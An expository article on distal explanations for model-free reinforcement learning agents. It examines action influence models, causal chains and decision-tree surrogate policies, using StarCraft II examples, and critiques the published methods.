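# Distal explanations for model-free reinforcement learning

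## Model-free agents, causal explanation and distal causes

A distal explanation explains an agent's action by naming an event beyond the next step, usually a later action that the present one makes possible. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make the behaviour of such agents understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field.

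The running example comes from StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which a player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains soldiers and tries to destroy an opponent's base. Madumal and his co-authors reduced the game to four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine, attack) and nine state variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) lists the variables as the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks, the enemy's location, the number, health and location of the agent's own units, and the counts of destroyed enemy units and destroyed enemy buildings. The agent receives reward only through the two counts of what it has destroyed.

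Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone watching asks why. The next state has one more depot, but no enemy unit or building has been destroyed, the reward for the step is zero, and a depot can neither fight nor produce anything that fights. The explanation lies in the rules of the game. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, list the relevant ones: new barracks require at least one depot, marines come from barracks, the number of depots limits the number of marines, and every unit costs money. The depot leads to reward only through barracks, marines and an attack, all several steps ahead.

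BuildMarines, a smaller task built on the same game, isolates the difficulty. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released it in *StarCraft II*. The agent starts with a limited base and earns reward only for marines, but it has to build workers, collect resources and put up depots and barracks before it can train any. Building a depot therefore earns no reward at that step. In the version that Yu and colleagues used, a game lasts 15 minutes and each new marine earns a reward of 1. *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019) ranks BuildMarines as the hardest of the published mini-games because its reward is so sparse.

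### What the agent learns and what it leaves out

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, here the possible combinations of the nine variables' values, and A is the set of actions. T gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state s and action a. R(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent can choose well without consulting the history.

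A policy π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. From time t onwards the agent collects the discounted return

G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

and learning aims at a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

Q-learning is a standard way to estimate the Q-values of the best policy from experience alone. After each step it revises one estimate by a rule that Saulières gives as

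Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. The bracket measures the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action.

A toy version of BuildMarines shows what this rule stores. Suppose each game has three moves, in which the agent builds a depot, then builds barracks, then trains one marine for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and every estimate starting at zero, the first game changes only the value of training the marine, to 1. In the second game the value of building barracks rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third the value of building the depot rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and from then on an agent that picks the highest value will open with a depot. The depot's value now reflects the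 later reward, but the table of values doesn't record that barracks come after the depot, that the reward comes from a marine, or even which state follows the depot.

The two main families of reinforcement learning methods differ in whether they learn a model. *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), an early survey, defines the model as knowledge of the transition function T and the reward function R. A model-based method learns a model and derives its behaviour from it, while a model-free method learns how to behave without one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction and divides model-free methods into two groups: value-based methods such as Q-learning, which obtain the policy from estimated values, and policy optimisation methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. The StarCraft II agent in the 2020 experiments learned with A3C, which trains a policy and a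 value function together. Neither is trained to predict the next state.

A model-based agent can start from "build a depot", compute the likely next state, choose an action there, and continue until barracks and marines appear. The agent therefore contains information about what leads to what, but this does not make it easy to explain. Yu and colleagues point out that the models in common use are densely connected neural networks, which may predict well without showing which variable influences which. With a model-free agent, someone who wants to explain the depot by the barracks has to get the information about what leads to what from outside the agent.

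It can come from the record of the agent's experience. A single step of experience is a transition (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Many algorithms save transitions and train on random batches of them, a technique called experience replay. The saved transitions are the replay data. In the toy game, the table of Q-values doesn't link the depot to its result, but the replay data do, because the first transition of each game lists the depot and the state that followed. The record can be used to follow a game forward from any move. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, the forerunner of the distal method, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) save all four items at each time step. The 2020 version saves only states and actions, which still show what came next if they are kept in order.

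Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI*, say that agents need their own kind of explanation because of this structure. An image classifier treats each picture separately, so an explanation of its output need only cover that picture's features. An agent, however, reaches a state partly because of what it did in the previous one. Dazeley and colleagues therefore argue that a sequence of past or predicted transitions can explain a choice in terms of a long-term goal, which a single input and output cannot do.

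### Explanations, causes and counterfactuals

An explanation has two parts: the event to be explained, called the explanandum, and the causes cited for it, called the explanans. In "Why P? Because Q", P is the explanandum and Q the explanans. For an agent, P is normally one action in one situation. People also ask why the agent did not take some other action. The two kinds of question are closely related, because Hilton (1991) argues that every why-question presupposes a contrast and that the right answer depends on it. His example is the question of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the implied contrast is with North Korea in 1951, an answer can cite the absence of any fear of nuclear retaliation in 1945. That answer would be irrelevant if the contrast were with a conventional bombing campaign. Similarly, "Why did the agent build a depot?" leaves the contrast unstated.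 The question may be why the agent did not build barracks, or why it did not attack at once, and these need different answers.

"Why" has a further ambiguity, which Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It can mean "how come", as in "Why are planets spherical?", which physics answers, or "what for", as in "Why are ball bearings spherical?", where the answer is a designer's purpose. Both questions apply to the depot. A "how come" answer would describe the training that raised its value, or the computation that produced the choice. A distal explanation is a "what for" answer, and it leaves open how much purpose the agent has.

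Miller, a co-author of the distal method, bases explanation on a counterfactual idea of cause. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. On this view, C caused E if E would not have occurred without C. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized this idea as the structural causal model. The model describes a situation with exogenous variables, which factors outside the model determine, and endogenous variables, each of which has a structural equation that computes its value from other variables. A context is a full assignment of values to the exogenous variables. Once the context is known, the equations determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

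*Distal Explanations* illustrates this with a robot that has to bring coffee to a user. Six yes-or-no variables describe the state: the robot's location (L), whether the robot is wet (W), whether it has an umbrella (Umb), whether it is raining (Rn), whether the robot has coffee (C), and whether the user has coffee (Usr). The robot can go, buy coffee, get the umbrella or deliver the coffee. Rain is exogenous, since nothing in the model determines it. The other five are endogenous, because the robot's actions can change them. The example works with a single structural equation,

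Usr = C and L

so that the user has coffee exactly when the robot has coffee and is in the right place. (The paper prints the right-hand side as C + L, but its text requires both.)

Suppose C = 1 and L = 1, so that Usr = 1. We can test whether the robot's having coffee was a cause by setting C to 0 and leaving L unchanged. Usr becomes 0, so the user would have had no coffee. Setting L to 0 and leaving C unchanged also makes Usr 0. The 2020 paper names the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as the actual cause, which its informal definition permits. Halpern and Pearl's definition, as Miller summarises it, also requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous. By that standard, C = 1 and L = 1 are each a cause, and the pair is only what Miller calls a sufficient cause. This difference mostly affects the length of an explanation. The definition of explanation in this tradition also excludes causes the listener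 already knows, so a user who can see the robot at the desk needs to be told only that it had coffee.

The coffee equation also leaves out the act of handing the coffee over. It makes the user's coffee depend on what the robot carries and where it stands. An ordinary structural causal model relates variables to each other, but people ask an agent about its actions. Action influence models, the 2019 paper's main device, therefore attach an action to each causal link.

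### Opportunity chains

People do not treat all sequences of causes alike. Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton and his colleagues distinguish five types of causal chain by how the earlier (distal) event relates to the later (proximal) one.

| Type of chain | Relation between the events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The outcome needs both events, in either order | Two people each toss a coin and win if both coins land heads |
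| Coincidental | The first event leads to the second this time, but not as a rule | A cigarette starts a house fire |
| Unfolding | The first event strongly constrains the second, here and in general | Pressing a switch sends current to a lamp, which lights |
| Opportunity | The first event makes the second possible | Someone installs a switch, which allows a person to press it and light the lamp |
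| Pre-emptive | The first event gets in before the second and robs it of its effect | A woman unlocks the car with her key just before her husband presses the remote |

The distal method is based on the opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. *Distal Explanations* gives the example of a storm that enables an accident without directly causing it. The storm leaves water on the ground, which makes ice possible the next day, and slipping on the ice causes the accident.

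The counterfactual test does not separate an enabling condition from a cause. If either the storm or the slip had not happened, there would have been no accident, so both pass the test. The difference is that an enabling event does not determine whether the next event happens. In the lamp example, pressing the switch makes the current flow and the light come on, but a switch that an electrician has installed may go unused for a year.

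In a game, a finished depot permits barracks, but they appear only if the agent then chooses to build them. The claim "the agent built a depot, which enabled it to build barracks" therefore combines a fact about the rules with a fact about the agent's behavior. The explanation needs both because the rules also permit actions this agent never takes, and some actions it usually takes after building a depot were already available.

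Several experiments tested which cause in a causal chain people pick out. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, used chains that mix human actions with physical causes and end in a bad outcome such as a forest fire. In a follow-up on unfolding chains, *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) found that people tend to prefer the more recent cause when every event is physical. When the remote cause is a human action, they trace the outcome back through the recent cause to the person. In a second experiment, these preferences followed people's judgements of whether a cause was sufficient for the outcome more closely than their judgements of whether the two vary together.

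In *Acting knowingly*, Hilton, McClure and Moir (2016) ran four experiments on opportunity chains, in which a physical event creates an opportunity and a later event uses it to produce an outcome. Participants judged a human action to be more of a cause when the person knew about the opportunity than when they did not. A purely counterfactual account of cause predicts no difference, because the outcome depends equally on the action in both cases. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the actor's awareness of the opportunity lets people infer that the actor produced the outcome deliberately.

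The toy Q-learner builds a depot and then barracks without storing any link between the two buildings. Yet the distal explanation "It built a depot so that it could build barracks" sounds as if the agent foresaw the opportunity. A neural network may encode more than a table of values does, but model-free training does not require it to.

People also accept a remote cause only if it reliably produces its effect. Nagel and Stephan (2016), in *Explanations in Causal Chains*, showed participants a single object of an unknown kind in which A always led to B and B to C. By default, the participants judged A crucial for C. When they learned that A failed to produce C in other objects of the same kind, they rated A as a worse explanation. By analogy, a depot is a good explanation of the barracks because the rule that connects them holds in every game. The depot explains a victory less well because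 the victory also depends on the enemy, the fighting and many later choices.

### From the remote past to the remote future

In all these experiments, people ask which earlier event to hold responsible for something that has happened. The 2020 method uses "distal" in a different sense, as the authors acknowledge. The psychologists use it for a cause remote in the past, but the method uses it for an action remote in the future, as seen from the agent's present choice.

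The reversal changes which event is explained, as well as the direction in time. In the chain "A enables B and B causes C", a psychologist explains C and calls A distal, whereas Madumal and his co-authors explain A and call B distal, with C as the goal in the background. In StarCraft II, for example, a psychologist might explain a marine by the depot that made room for it, while the 2020 method explains the depot by the marine. The psychologist Bertram Malle's account of how people explain behaviour, as Miller presents it, includes a related category. A person giving an "enabling factor" explanation takes the actor's intention for granted and says what allowed the action to succeed. A depot is an enabling factor of the barracks in that sense, but a distal explanation uses the relation between them to explain the depot.

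Taken literally, explaining an action by a future event implies that the later event caused the earlier one. Such an explanation can be understood in two other ways. The first treats the future event as the content of a goal, as when people say that someone went to the shop for milk. The second treats it as a reference to the agent's training. In past games, depots led to barracks, barracks to marines and marines to reward, so the update rule raised the value of depots. On this reading, the mention of barracks refers to a pattern in earlier experience. The barracks that the agent is about to build do not influence its choice, and may never be built if the enemy attacks first.

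People seem ready to explain behaviour by both past and future events. Dazeley and colleagues draw on a model of everyday explanation by Gisela Böhm and Hans-Rüdiger Pfister, in which people explain an action by what came before it and what is likely to come next. Goals in this model represent future states that a person strives for. The evidence that people also look forward when explaining agents comes from 240 explanations that participants wrote about StarCraft II agents. Many of these explanations mention a future action.

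### Which question needs which access

Whoever produces an explanation can claim only what they had the means to find out. Answering the three similar-sounding questions about the depot requires different access to the agent and its environment.

*What state would have changed the agent's choice?* We can answer this by querying the policy, without running the game or having the training data. For example, if an agent with one depot and two barracks chooses to build a second depot, we can copy the state, change the number of depots to three, and run the policy again. If the output is now "build barracks", the counterfactual is that the agent would have built barracks with three depots. Saulières defines a counterfactual explanation in these terms, as the part of the input that one must modify to change the model's output. Someone who has only recordings of play can train a simple imitation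 of the policy and query that instead, though the imitation may contain errors. Even the real policy will return an action for states that the game can never produce, such as one with a fraction of a barracks. The query also doesn't simulate what happens next, so the answer contains no information about consequences.

Replay data are enough to estimate what usually follows an action. For example, one can collect the moments when the agent built a depot in a similar state and count how often each action appears in the next several steps. If barracks follow within five steps on 90 of 100 occasions, the estimated probability is 0.9, and calculating it requires no knowledge of the rules. Yu and colleagues note that tracing the effects of an action the agent took requires no simulation if data on the later states and actions are available. The 2020 method predicts distal actions in a similar but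 more flexible way, using a neural network that learns from sequences of states and actions.

The count yields an association. An agent in BuildMarines that always added a worker after a depot would produce an equally regular pattern, although depots do not enable workers in the way they enable barracks. Telling enabling from mere succession requires more, such as the rules, a causal graph, or enough games in which the agent tried to build without a depot. Madumal and his co-authors rely on a hand-drawn graph.

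An agent takes only one action at a time, so its record cannot show what a different action in the same state would have led to. A value-based agent's Q-values give part of the answer. If Q is 0.81 for the depot and 0.6 for an alternative, the expected reward is 0.21 lower for the alternative, but one cannot tell from these values what would have gone wrong. Replay data may help if the agent tried the alternative earlier in a similar state. However, such trials mostly come from the exploratory phase of training, so their outcomes reflect an older, less capable policy.

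A proper answer requires some account of the environment's dynamics, which can be the written rules, a simulator that can be reset to the state in question, or a model learned from data. One starts from the alternative action, computes the next state, uses the policy to choose the next action, and repeats. Yu and colleagues do this with a learned model, simulating the most likely course of events for a fixed number of steps. Knowledge of the environment is not enough by itself, because the policy chooses every action after the first. In their 2019 paper, Madumal and colleagues argue that a policy alone cannot support "why not" answers either, because these concern events that never happened and model-free agents lack the dynamics needed to describe them. They therefore assume a causal graph and learn only approximate equations for its links, which they consider easier than learning a full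 model and good enough for explanation. These equations belong to the explanation system, and the agent did not use them to choose its depot.

"Why not build barracks?" can be a question about other states or about other actions, and the two can have different answers. Imagine a badly trained agent that builds depots when barracks would have won the game sooner. Simulating the alternative would show that barracks were the better move, so it could not justify the agent's choice. Querying the policy would still find the change of state that would make the agent build barracks. In *Distal Explanations*, Madumal and his co-authors make a related criticism of their own earlier work: equations that describe the environment can show that an action was sensible, but not what led the agent to pick it. They use a decision tree that imitates the policy to explain the choice itself, and keep the earlier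 causal graph to connect the action with its rewards.

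## Action influence models: tracing an action to its rewards

An action influence model is a causal graph of a task in which every arrow is labeled with an action. Madumal and colleagues posted a draft of the idea in 2019 and published a revised version in 2020 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. A person draws the graph. While the agent trains, a regression program fits equations for how each action affects the graph's variables. To explain an action, another program follows the arrows from the variable the action changes to the agent's rewards.

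### The graph

Unlike an ordinary structural causal model, an action influence model can have several equations for one variable, because the variable may depend on different things under different actions. F(X.A) is the equation that gives the value of variable X when the agent takes action A. Since the game state gives a value for every variable, the program can fill in the whole graph and ignore the exogenous variables. The filled-in graph is called the actual instantiation.

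The StarCraft II graph connects the game's nine state variables with twelve arrows. The variables are W (workers), S (supply depots), B (barracks), E (enemy location), An (number of own units), Ah (health of own units), Al (location of own units), Du (destroyed units) and Db (destroyed buildings).

| Action | Variable it changes | Inputs to the equation | Rest of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot (As) | S | W | An, then Du and Db |
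| Build barracks (Ab) | B | W | An, then Du and Db |
| Train marine (Am) | An | S, B | Du and Db |
| Attack (Aa) | Du and Db | An, Ah, Al, E | none |

The number of units the agent has, for example, depends on depots and barracks only when the agent trains a marine, so the equation is An = F(An.Am)(S, B). Du and Db have no outgoing arrows, so they are by definition the model's reward variables.

This graph needs five equations, since an attack changes two variables. Yu and colleagues, who later learned such models from data, count one equation for every pair of action and variable. That would give 36 equations here, but 31 of the pairs have no arrow. No arrow points to W, E, Ah or Al, so the model treats the health and location of the agent's units as given, even though fighting affects both.

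The hand-drawn graph also has no arrow from depots to barracks, so no path corresponds to the explanation "it built a depot so that it could build barracks". The graph connects depots to marines, which fits the rule that depots limit the number of marines, but it omits the rule that barracks require a depot. The graph that Yu and colleagues learned for BuildMarines does contain the arrow from depots to barracks.

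Labelling the arrows with actions shows which dependences hold under each action. An ordinary causal graph treats the action as one more variable and has to draw every dependence that holds under any action. Yu and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and can suck up dirt. With labelled arrows, a reader can see that the cleaner's position affects the dirt when it sucks but not when it moves.

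The labels work less well when an agent commands many units at once. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that units in a strategy game have fixed abilities, so an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base will appear whenever those units are destroying it, which someone watching the game can already see. A change in one variable may also result from many simultaneous moves by both sides, in which case no single action can label the arrow. The objection has some force here, since "attack" labels eight of the twelve arrows. These arrows connect an army's size, health and position to the damage it does, which most players would assume anyway.

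### Answering "why?"

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a depot. The program finds the arrow labelled As and takes the variable at its head, S. From there it follows each branch of arrows to its end and collects every variable it passes. The complete explanation consists of the head variable (S), the intermediate variable (An) and the reward variables (Du and Db), each with its current value.

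In a large graph, such a list could overwhelm the listener. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the first and last links of the chain. The first link, labelled with the action, supplies the head variable, which the action changes. The last link supplies the reward variable and its immediate cause. The head variable is meant to give the short-term reason for the action. The immediate cause of the reward represents the long-term goal, because a reward alone is only a number.

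Madumal and colleagues justify the emphasis on goals with a 1997 study by John McClure and Denis Hilton, although its subtitle is *When preconditions are better explanations than goals* and a depot is a precondition. They also assume no knowledge of the listener, so the rule never omits a cause because the listener already knows it.

The rule doesn't shorten any path in the StarCraft II graph. The paths from depots and barracks have only one intermediate variable, An, which has to stay because it is also the immediate cause of the rewards. The paths for training and attacking are even shorter. If the graph included the missing link from S to B, the depot's path would run from S through B and An to Du and Db. The formal definition would then keep S, An, Du and Db but delete B, the barracks, which a player would probably mention first.

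### Fitting the equations

The graph says which variables matter to which, but not by how much. To estimate the amounts, the program fits the equations to replay data. For a transition (s, a, r, s′) in which the agent trained a marine, it updates only the equation F(An.Am). The inputs are the numbers of depots and barracks in s, and the target is the number of units in s′. With linear regression the equation has the form

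An = c + w₁S + w₂B

and the program adjusts c, w₁ and w₂ to reduce the gap between predicted and recorded values. Madumal and colleagues also tried decision trees and small neural networks in place of the straight line, and concluded that linear regression was adequate in most cases.

Because the data is split by action, an agent that seldom builds barracks supplies few examples for the barracks equation, even if it plays for a long time. Yu and colleagues criticise direct learning of such models for this inefficiency. A linear equation also fits the game's rules poorly, because marines require both barracks and enough depots, just as the user in the coffee example needs both the coffee and the robot in the right place. In a linear equation, each depot adds the same number of marines whether the agent has five barracks or none. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that linearity was a strong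 assumption for StarCraft II.

A more serious problem is that the published depot equation, F(S.As)(W), predicts the number of depots from the number of workers alone. Building a depot adds one to the current number, S, so a model of the action's effect would need S as an input. Without it, the regression can only learn how many depots the agent tends to have.

Suppose the agent built a depot on three occasions when it had 12 workers, and ended up with two, three and four depots. The best single prediction for 12 workers is three. If the agent now has one depot and builds another, it will have two, but the equation still returns three, as it would for an agent with six depots. The prediction reflects how many depots the agent usually has after building with 12 workers more than it reflects the effect of building one.

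### Why not build barracks?

The 2020 version works through one contrastive example. The agent builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks instead. The current state, with the irrelevant variables left out, is

W = 12, S = 1, B = 2, An = 22, Du = 10, Db = 7

To answer, the program constructs a counterfactual instantiation, a second set of values associated with the alternative action. The authors give it as

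W = 12, S = 3, B = 2, An = 22, Du = 10, Db = 7

Only the number of depots, S, differs. The program contrasts S = 1 with S = 3, adds the reward variables, and inserts the result into a sentence template. The resulting explanation is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The change from one depot to three does not follow from the paper's definition. Under that definition, variables that come before the alternative action in the graph keep their current values, and the structural equations recompute the variables that come after it. The alternative action here is building barracks. W comes before it and stays at 12. B, An, Du and Db come after it, so the equations should recompute them. S, the number of depots, is on a separate branch, and nothing in the definition permits it to change. Adding the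 missing arrow from depots to barracks would not allow the change either, because S would then come before the action and have to stay at 1.

The example therefore changes the one variable that should have stayed fixed, and leaves alone the four that the program should have recomputed. Those four might keep their values by coincidence, for instance if the barracks equation happened to return 2 for 12 workers, but no coincidence can turn one depot into three. The next step fails too. A minimally complete contrastive explanation compares the variables on the path of the actual action with those on the path of the alternative, and S isn't on the barracks path, so it has no second value to compare. (The printed formula also selects the variable-value pairs that the two paths share, while the text asks for the differences.)

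Taken literally, the definition gives a strange answer because it compares the present with the future of the alternative action. Suppose the equations predict that building barracks would lead to three barracks and eventually 26 units. The explanation for the depot uses the current state, with 22 units, while the explanation for the barracks uses the simulated state, with 26. This difference seems like a reason to build the barracks. A fair comparison would simulate both actions and might show 30 units after the depot and 26 after the barracks.

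The 3 most likely comes from the depot equation, which could return three depots as the normal number for an agent with 12 workers. Madumal and colleagues write that the example needs the "optimal/maximum value" of S at that moment, and their 2019 draft used optimal values more openly. In the draft's example, the agent trained a marine, the question was again why it didn't build barracks, and the answer was that two barracks was already the optimal number. The draft also contained a rule, absent from the published version, for choosing among several explanations. The rule was to prefer the one whose current values are furthest from their optimal values, because it will surprise the listener most.

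If so, the answer means that the agent has fewer depots than usual, which may well be a sensible reason to build one but has nothing to do with barracks. The program would give the same answer to "why not attack?" and "why not train a marine?", because in each case the agent has one depot and the equation returns three.

The example can be read another way, because the counterfactual instantiation is described informally as the conditions under which the agent would select the alternative action. On that reading, S = 3 means that an agent with three depots would have built barracks. This would be a proper contrast, but it is a claim about the policy, and it can't be derived from the action influence model, which contains no policy. *Distal Explanations* restates the definition without the rule about variables before and after the action, and refers only to a counterfactual state. That wording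 allows S = 3 but gives no method for finding it.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues also use the equations to predict what the agent will do next. They reason that a model too inaccurate to do this would not be useful to a person either. The program runs every equation on the current state and calculates the absolute difference between each prediction and the variable's current value. It then returns the action attached to the equation with the largest difference.

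In the state above, suppose the equations return S = 3, B = 2, An = 23, Du = 11 and Db = 7. The differences are 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The depot equation has the largest difference, so the program predicts that the agent will build a depot.

The authors call the rule an approximation and justify it by saying that the agent tries to follow the optimal policy and will take the action with the biggest impact in correcting its course. This assumes that the equations return values the agent is aiming for, and that the agent always deals with the largest gap first. Reinforcement learning guarantees neither. The agent learns to maximise expected return, and a small change can be worth more than a large one. For example, an attack that destroys the enemy's last building changes Db by only 1.

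The scale of each variable also matters. If the equation for own units had returned 26 instead of 23, its difference would have been 4, and the program would have predicted a marine even though the shortage of depots was the same. An army has dozens of units and a base has only a handful of depots, but the published procedure does not put the two counts on a common scale. It also ignores the sign of the difference. If an agent has six depots and the equation returns three, the difference is 3, and the program may predict that the agent will build a seventh.

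The procedure with linear equations predicted the StarCraft II agent's actions correctly 94.7% of the time, but only about 57% in a simulated walking task. The StarCraft II score may be high because the equations reflect the agent's habits. An agent that usually has three depots at a certain stage will tend to build one when it has fewer, so a rule based on departures from the usual level will often predict its action correctly. The score is therefore weak evidence that the equations describe how the game works.

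### Is this a model of the environment?

The equations take the current state and an action and return a later value, as a transition function does. One could therefore object that the explanation system has to learn how the environment responds to actions, and so seems to need the model that a model-free agent does without.

Madumal and colleagues reply that the equations only need to be good enough for explanation, and that the causal directions drawn by hand can be tested with data.

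This reply addresses how good the model has to be, but an action influence model is still a model of the environment. Madumal and colleagues describe it as an approximation to the environment's causal model, and Zhang and colleagues classify such models as estimates of how individual actions influence state transitions. Yu and colleagues show that a model built for explanation can differ little from one built for training. They consider the original equations too inaccurate for training a policy, so they build a more accurate model that can be converted into an action influence model. They then train agents partly on experience simulated by this model and use the same model to explain the agents' choices. The agents performed nearly as well as agents trained with dense neural networks.

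Yu and colleagues' model is more accurate partly because each arrow runs from a variable at one step to a variable at the next, so the model can use the current number of depots to predict the next number.

The StarCraft II agent is still model-free, but the system that explains it has a crude model of the environment. This model covers only five of the nine variables, returns a single value where the transition function gives a probability distribution, and doesn't separate the effects of actions from what the agent usually does.

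*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives a theoretical vocabulary for this mixture. It distinguishes a model of the environment, which predicts observations for any future actions, from a model of the agent, which predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts only the sequences that this agent and this environment produce together. Replay data record these joint sequences, so if an agent never has more than four depots, the data cannot show what a fifth would do. An equation fitted to such data may predict well during ordinary play but badly for the hypothetical states that "why not" questions involve.

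How accurate the equations must be depends on how the explanation uses them. The answer to "why did you build a depot?" uses only the graph and the current values, so errors in the equations do not affect it. The published answer to "why not build barracks?" uses the predicted number of depots, but only to state that the agent aims for more than it has now. The current number is one, so predictions of two and five would give the same answer, and an error matters only if the prediction falls below one.

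The equations need to be more accurate when the program simulates an alternative, because an error in the predicted number of barracks enters the equation for marines, and the error in marines enters the equations for destroyed units and buildings. The reply is much weaker for this use, and the paper offers little to support it. It reports how often the procedure identifies the right action and how long the equations take to fit, but not how close the predicted values are to the real ones.

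The meaning of "good enough" is also somewhat ambiguous. The 2019 draft says the equations "can be wrong but still useful for the explainee", while the published version says only that they can be approximate. A wrong equation can produce an explanation that helps someone anticipate the agent, but it can't support a claim about what would have happened if the agent had built barracks.

### No later action, and no reason for the choice

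The path from a depot to the rewards follows arrows labelled with the actions "train marine" and "attack", but the explanation includes only the variables. A listener learns that depots matter to the number of units and to the destruction of the enemy, but not that the agent is about to train marines. Simulating the path forward also assumes these later actions without stating them, because the program can compute the number of units only with an equation that applies when the agent trains a marine.

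Printing the labels would be easy, but it would only partly solve the problem. The path lists actions that could turn a depot into reward. Because the graph is the same at every moment of the game and for every agent, it doesn't show which of those actions this agent will take, or how soon. An agent that has just built a depot might build three more before it trains anything.

For the same reason, the model cannot explain the choice itself. If an agent that picks its actions at random built a depot in the same state, the program would find the same arrow, follow the same path and report the same values, so the random agent would appear to have built its depot to destroy the enemy. For "why" questions, this gap arises because the answer uses neither the structural equations nor the policy, although Madumal and his co-authors later blamed the equations. The fitted equations reflect some of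 the agent's behaviour, as the depot equation shows, but they average over everything it did in training, including its early mistakes, so they can't show which features of the present state led it to choose a depot.

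## Explaining the policy with a decision tree: "why" and "why not"

An action influence model gives the same explanation for building a depot whether the agent is skilled or acts at random. *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the distal paper, accounts for the agent's own choices by training a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree is a surrogate policy that takes the same state as the agent and predicts the agent's action. An explanation then names the variables that the tree tests and that also lie on the path from the action to its rewards in the hand-drawn graph.

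### A tree with four leaves

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one state variable with a threshold, called the decision boundary, and each leaf at the end holds an action. The tree is trained on state-action pairs saved at every step while the agent learns. The training algorithm looks for the variable and threshold that best separate the actions, splits the data there, and repeats this on each side.

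Madumal and colleagues stop splitting the tree when it has as many leaves as the agent has actions. Without this limit, the program would keep splitting until every leaf held examples of only one action. The StarCraft II agent has four actions, so its tree has four leaves and three tests, which can use at most three of the nine state variables. Madumal and colleagues intend each leaf to stand for a different action, but the limit does not guarantee this. If the agent seldom attacks, two leaves may predict building depots and none may predict attacking.

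In the published example, two tests lead to a depot: the agent has at most five units of its own and more than two barracks. If it has at most five units and at most two barracks, the tree predicts barracks. The third test must apply to larger armies. If its boundary is at 18 units, which would fit another of the paper's examples, the whole tree would be as follows.

| Own units (An) | Barracks (B) | Predicted action |
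|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | Build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | More than 2 | Build supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | Any number | Train marine |
| More than 18 | Any number | Attack |

Three tests can't cover every situation. In the 2019 paper's worked example, the agent built a depot when it had 22 units and two barracks, but this tree would have predicted an attack. The method has no good explanation for such a case. If the program follows the present state down the tree, it collects reasons for attacking. If it looks up the depot leaf, as the pseudocode for "why not" questions does, it returns the condition "five units or fewer", which is false because the agent had 22. The program could avoid both errors by comparing the tree's prediction with the agent's actual action and giving no explanation when they differ.

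The training data also mix good and bad play, because the agent was still learning when it produced them. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by running the finished policy for 1,000 episodes and recording its action in every state it visits. This requires an agent that can still be run, whereas the 2020 method needs only saved training data.

### Own units or barracks?

To answer "why did the agent build a depot?", the program takes the variables tested on the way to the depot leaf and keeps those that are also intermediate variables on the action's causal path. It then adds the reward variables and fills in the current values.

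The paper gives two different results for the depot. The text names barracks as the shared variable, while the printed example names the agent's own units. The depot's causal path settles the matter, because own units (An) are its only intermediate variable. The tree tests An and B on the way to the depot leaf. The overlap is An, and the printed example is right. Barracks lie on a separate branch. (The printed example has a slip of its own: it sets the number of barracks to one, and this tree never predicts a depot with fewer than three.)

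If the agent has four units, the explanation is that it built a depot because it has only four units and its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The explanation includes the number of units because that helps to predict what this particular agent does, which is an improvement on the action influence model. But it omits the other half of the tree's rule, which predicts a depot only if the agent already has enough barracks. Many listeners would want to know that, but the program drops it because barracks do not lie between a depot and its rewards.

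The definition works worse for the other actions. The paths for training a marine and for attacking have no intermediate variables. Under a literal reading of the definition, the answer to "why attack?" is only that the agent's goal is to destroy units and buildings, although the tree predicts the attack from the size of the army. If the path also included the variable that an action changes, the answer about marines would include An again. The answer about attacking would still omit army size, which is an input to the attack's effects and comes before the path begins.

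### Moving a boundary

For "why not build barracks?", the program looks for a different state in which the tree would predict something else. Suppose the agent has four units and three barracks and builds a depot. The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the tests on the way to the action the agent took. Here they are An ≤ 5 and B > 2.
2. Take the test nearest the leaf and compute a value just across its boundary, using a shift of 0.01. For B > 2 the value is 1.99.
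3. Put that value into a copy of the current state and leave every other variable alone.
4. Run the tree on the copy and record the variables it tests on the way to the new action. Then return to the original state and repeat with the next test.

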